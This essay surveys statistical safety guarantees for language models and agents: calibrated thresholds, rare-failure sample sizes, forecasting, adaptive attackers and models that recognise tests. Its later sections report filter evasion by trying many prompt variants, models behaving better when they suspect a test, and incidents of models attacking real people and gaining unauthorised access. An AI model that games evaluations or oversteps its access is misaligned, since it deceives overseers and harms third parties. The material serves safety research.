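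Leaks of private data often take several steps. An agent might read a private certificate, copy part of it into a note and later email the note to an outsider. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging such harm over steps understates it, just as averaging over fields does.

Of 984 recorded AgentDojo runs of the model Qwen2.5-14B, 13.3% contained a harmful event without any defence. A threshold calibrated to limit harmful events per action to 5% gave a measured rate of 2.7%, but 13.3% of runs were still harmful, so the defence had no measurable effect. The per-action rate was low because the runs contained long sequences of harmless actions.

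Yu and colleagues instead assign a loss of 1 to the whole run if any harmful event happens before their program stops the agent, so only whole runs have to be exchangeable. With a 5% limit on harmful runs, 3.5% of runs were harmful. At 2.5%, the agent completed fewer than 1% of its tasks, compared with 43.6% without a defence. With another model, Qwen3-14B, the program stopped nearly every run even at the 5% limit.

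A firm could combine this loss with separate roles by counting a run as harmful if any of its destination fields has a violation. Rahman and colleagues mention this as a way to handle several related fields in one run. This approach matters most for agents that make many payments, because a 1% violation rate per field could affect up to 10% of runs with ten payments each.

Yu and colleagues detect harmful events with fixed rules. For leaks, the rules check for an exact marker from the private data in an outgoing message or payment. An agent that paraphrased the certificate before emailing it could leak its contents without the rules recording a loss. The 3.5% is therefore a rate of detected harm, and nobody has independently checked how many harmful events the rules miss.

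## Rare failures, attackers and models that recognise tests

### How many clean trials a rare failure requires

Suppose a firm runs its tool on 3,000 requests and finds no harmful output. If the trials are independent and the true rate of harmful outputs is p, the probability of n clean trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

This equals 5% when p is about 3/n. The firm can therefore rule out rates above 0.1% with 95% confidence. But at 0.1%, a million requests would still produce 1,000 harmful outputs.

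| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million requests | Checking time at one minute per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 500 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 50,000 hours |

The last row represents about 25 years of work for one person. A single failure among the trials raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Even conformal risk control, with its weaker guarantee, needs at least 999,999 examples for a target of one in a million.

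An automatic judge is cheaper, but its errors matter more when failures are rare. If it wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, three million trials produce 300 false alarms for people to recheck. The share of harmful outputs it misses is even harder to estimate, because that requires known failures, and a test with no detected failures doesn't supply any.

Risk control also requires a loss with an upper limit. If the limit is B instead of 1, the rule for choosing a threshold becomes

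(sum of the n calibration losses + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Suppose the loss is money and the worst possible mistake costs $10 million. Even with no losses in 999 calibration cases, the left side is $10,000 per request, so the firm can't promise anything lower. Capping the recorded loss at $100,000 would reduce this to $100, but the guarantee would count a $10 million mistake as a $100,000 one. The cap is harmless only if something enforces it, such as a payment system that rejects larger transfers, and nothing similar limits the harm from a fatal dose. The firm can still give every catastrophe a loss of 1 and bound how often one happens, but it needs the sample sizes in the table to do so.

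### Time to the first unsafe answer

A failure rate averages over prompts, although some prompts are far more dangerous than others. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict for each prompt how many answers the model will generate before an unsafe one appears. They define the time-to-unsafe-sampling T as the number of the first unsafe answer. If answers are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, then

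P(T ≥ L) = (1 − p)^(L−1).

For p = 0.1%, the largest L that keeps this probability at 90% or more is 106. The aim is to compute such a lower bound L for each new prompt without generating any answers to it.

Most test runs end before anything unsafe happens. A run of 100 safe answers shows only that T is above 100. Statisticians call such an observation censored, as when a patient is still alive at the end of a medical trial. Candès, Lei and Ren (2021), in *Conformalized Survival Analysis*, adapted conformal prediction to censored data. Treating every unfinished run as if it failed at its last answer gives a valid bound, but one that can be far too low. Candès and colleagues prove that any method must be this cautious if it has to work under every possible rule for when observation stops. Medical researchers usually have to estimate that rule, but someone testing a language model chooses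 it and so knows it exactly.

Davidov and colleagues use this knowledge as follows:

1. On separate training prompts, draw many answers and train a predictor of T. For any prompt, it can supply a range of candidate bounds, from cautious to bold.
2. For each calibration prompt, take a fairly bold candidate bound, capped at a maximum M. With probability π, draw that many answers, stopping early only if one is unsafe. Otherwise, draw none.
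3. Give each tested prompt a weight of 1/π, so that a prompt with a one-in-four chance of testing counts for four.
4. For each level of boldness, add up the weights of the prompts that produced an unsafe answer before their bound, and divide by the number of calibration prompts. This estimates how often bounds at that level fail.
5. Choose the boldest level for which this estimate is at most α, and at most α for every more cautious level too.

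Large weights make the estimate in step 4 unstable, so the method uses the testing probabilities π that minimise the average weight within a total sampling budget. Suppose one prompt needs 100 draws, another needs 400, and the budget is 200 draws on average. Splitting the budget evenly means always testing the first prompt and testing the second a quarter of the time, which gives weights of 1 and 4, with an average of 2.5. The optimal plan tests them with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, which gives weights of 1.5 and 3, with an average of 2.25.

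With confidence 1 − δ over the data, the bound satisfies

P(T ≥ L) ≥ 1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) · ln(1/δ)/n),

where n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest possible weight. The last term can be substantial. With about 19,900 prompts, γ = 2 and δ = 5%, it is 4.4 percentage points, so a 90% target yields a guarantee of 85.6%. With 1,000 prompts it is almost 20 points.

Those 19,900 prompts come from the paper's main experiment, which used the 99,442 sentence beginnings in RealToxicityPrompts and the small model Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers generated about 30 million answers, and the program Detoxify judged which were toxic. The average budget ranged from 10 to 1,200 draws per calibration prompt. At every budget, the bounds held for close to the targeted 90% of test prompts, and larger budgets gave higher bounds. The predictor's uncalibrated bounds were lower than necessary. A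 simpler plan that ignored the prompt when choosing stopping points gave invalid bounds at small budgets. Each method ran five times on the same split of the prompts, so the small variation between runs reflects chance in the sampling but not in the choice of prompts.

The theorem assumes that calibration prompts and later ones are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that testers fix the effort for each prompt before seeing its answers. If they extended the runs in which early answers looked borderline, the long runs would contain too many risky prompts, and the weights would not correct for that. However, a regenerated answer may depend on earlier answers to the same prompt, as long as the deployed tool regenerates answers the same way as in calibration.

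The bound can never exceed γ times the average budget, which was 2,400 draws in the largest test. To promise a million safe draws with γ = 2, a firm would need an average budget of 500,000 draws per prompt, or about 10 billion draws in total for a calibration set of this size. The method therefore helps with uncommon failures but not with the rarest ones.

Davidov and colleagues suggest using the bounds to flag risky prompts or limit how often users can regenerate an answer. But the guarantee is marginal, so if a firm allows unrestricted regeneration wherever the bound exceeds 1,000, more than 10% of those prompts could produce an unsafe answer before reaching their bound.

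### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures at query volumes that nobody has tested. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows a given behaviour. When the behaviour is producing a specific harmful sentence, they can calculate this directly from the model's token probabilities, so they can measure a probability of one in 100 million without sampling 100 million answers.

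As the number of queries n grows, the highest elicitation probability among them grows too. Results from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggest that under fairly general conditions

−log(highest probability) ≈ C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. Suppose the highest probability is about 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten highest probabilities in a test set.

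They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

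A more realistic test involved drawing many answers to each query and counting any that contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether some query would succeed more than half the time. They also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where their estimates of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

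Small risks can also add up over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

These forecasts extend further than the bounds of Davidov and colleagues because they assume a particular shape for the tail, but they have no error rate that holds if the shape is wrong. Suppose one query in 10,000 contains an odd phrase that always makes the model comply, while similar phrases have no effect. A test of 1,000 queries would miss the phrase 90% of the time, and its ten highest probabilities would then give no evidence of it. The method works when the worst queries are extreme versions of queries in the test. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they do not consider attackers who adapt to the model.

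### Attackers

If an attacker chooses an input after learning what the tool lets through, that input isn't exchangeable with the calibration examples, which were collected before the threshold was set. A larger calibration set doesn't help, because the attacker would still choose the input in response to the threshold.

Suppose a filter blocks 99% of the harmful prompts in its calibration set. If an attacker writes 100 versions of a prompt and each has an independent 1% chance of passing, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. An attacker who has a copy of the filter can test the versions offline and send only one that passes, so the firm never receives the failed attempts.

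A firm can respond by calibrating on attacks. It runs a known attack program on a set of harmful requests and treats each complete run as one example, with a loss of 1 if any attempt succeeds. The guarantee then covers new requests that the same program attacks with the same number of attempts. Time-to-unsafe-sampling can also describe such runs, with T as the number of attempts until the model complies, even if the program rewrites the prompt after each refusal. But the guarantee doesn't cover programs that nobody has written yet, and it weakens if attackers can switch methods. If each of ten attack families is limited to a 1% success rate, an attacker who tries all ten may succeed up to 10% of the time.

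A worst-case bound can also cover limited changes to the input. Suppose a filter blocks prompts with a risk score of at least t, which catches 95% of harmful prompts. If an attacker's edits can lower the score by at most ε, lowering the threshold to t − ε still blocks those prompts after any such edit. This works even if the attacker knows the threshold, provided the original prompts resemble the calibration prompts.

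The firm has to prove that ε is small, but it can't test every edit. A prompt of 100 tokens with up to three replacements from a vocabulary of 100,000 has more than 10²⁰ versions. The firm can instead average the score over many copies that each keep a random 5% of the tokens. At most 15% of the copies contain any of three altered tokens, so if scores lie between 0 and 1, the average moves by at most 0.15. However, a score based on 5% of a prompt is not very informative, and lowering the threshold by 0.15 to allow for this change blocks more harmless prompts. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who paraphrases the whole prompt.

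The firm can also recalibrate, but only after someone notices the new attack. That delay may be acceptable if the failures are rude replies, but recalibration helps little if the first successful attack does irreversible damage. A determined attacker can also adapt to each new threshold.

### Models that recognise a test

Exchangeability can also fail without an attacker, if the model behaves differently in tests than in use. The model's outputs would have the same distribution in both settings if everything it read were the same. Testing on prompts copied from real use doesn't ensure this, because an agent also reads file names, dates and tool results. An inbox with three messages, for example, might reveal to the agent that it is in a test.

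Suppose the model suspects a test in a share s_test of tests and a share s_use of real cases. Let h_yes be its rate of harmful actions when it suspects a test and h_no the rate when it doesn't. If nothing else differs, then

harm rate in use − harm rate in tests = (s_test − s_use) · (h_no − h_yes).

The gap disappears if the model is equally suspicious in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour. But suppose the model suspects it is being tested in 96% of tests and 5% of real cases, and does harm in 1% of cases when it has no suspicion and in none when it does. The harm rate is then 0.04% in tests and 0.95% in use. A run of 3,000 tests would have a 30% chance of finding no harm, and that result would seem to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%.

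The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the same figure. The figure shows that the model often raised the possibility, not that it was convinced or acted differently as a result. Comparing it with real use would require measuring how often the same thought occurs there.

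If a tester kept only the other 4% of cases, 3,000 clean trials would shrink to 120, enough to rule out only failure rates above about 2.5%. Even in some of those, the model might have recognised the test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and measured separately whether their internal states distinguished tests, whether their outputs mentioned the tests, and whether artificially changing those internal states altered behaviour. The three measures did not match. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

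There is less evidence on behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and sometimes added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The results come from one task, chosen because an earlier experiment suggested it would be revealing, and peralice calls them very tentative.

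cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls consistent behaviour under suspicion "evaluation invariance" and argues that it matters more than whether a model notices tests. Anthropic's own report on Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that it offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. A choice influenced by suspicion could be as harmless as adding a remark about the test.

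A model may also do more harm when it suspects a test, and it may suspect one when the case is real. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

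A firm can estimate h_no − h_yes by randomly adding or removing cues while keeping the task fixed, as peralice did with a single line. This measures the response to those cues but not to others that the firm hasn't noticed. The firm can also calibrate on a random sample of real cases, labelled afterwards. Suspicion is then as common in the calibration set as in later use, so it no longer breaks exchangeability. This requires the tool to be in use already, so it suits wrong answers about opening hours but not failures that must never happen.

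### The dispute over quantitative safety guarantees

Some researchers want numerical guarantees for these failures. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. This resembles a probabilistic contract whose assumption is the world model. Its main advantage is that a proof can cover situations nobody has sampled, so it could support a limit of one in a million without three million trials. Outsiders can also check the assumptions, because they are explicit. Aviation works partly this way, with numerical limits on catastrophic failures far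 too rare to measure in test flights.

The opposing view is that the failures that matter most come from circumstances that neither the sample nor the world model includes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in security evaluations built by the same partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity.

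Four incidents in 481 million is a rate of one in 120 million, but three of them came from a group of about 141,000 transcripts, where the rate was one in 47,000. Neither rate can be used to predict what will happen after the next configuration error. A proof might not have helped either, because its world model would probably have described the test environment as having no internet access.

Suppose a proof limits the probability of a catastrophe to one in a million if its assumptions hold, and there is a 1% chance that they don't. The overall limit is then about 1%, and tightening the proof's limit to one in a billion would barely change it. Supporters of quantitative guarantees can answer that this is a reason to test the assumptions, and that giving up the number would not make the assumptions more likely to hold.

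Companies also argue for safety in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls unknown severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful tendencies that show up across many situations, "very unlikely". It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, details of the training process and alignment tests. This approach can use evidence that doesn't fit into a calibration set, but readers can't tell whether "very unlikely" means 1% or 0.01%. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than believed.

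The objection is weak against guarantees for frequent, limited and visible errors, such as wrong answers to pharmacists' questions, because the sample contains many such errors, but it seems largely right about catastrophes. A firm that offers a bound of one in a million should therefore also estimate the probability that the bound's assumptions are false, since that probability will usually be higher than the bound.
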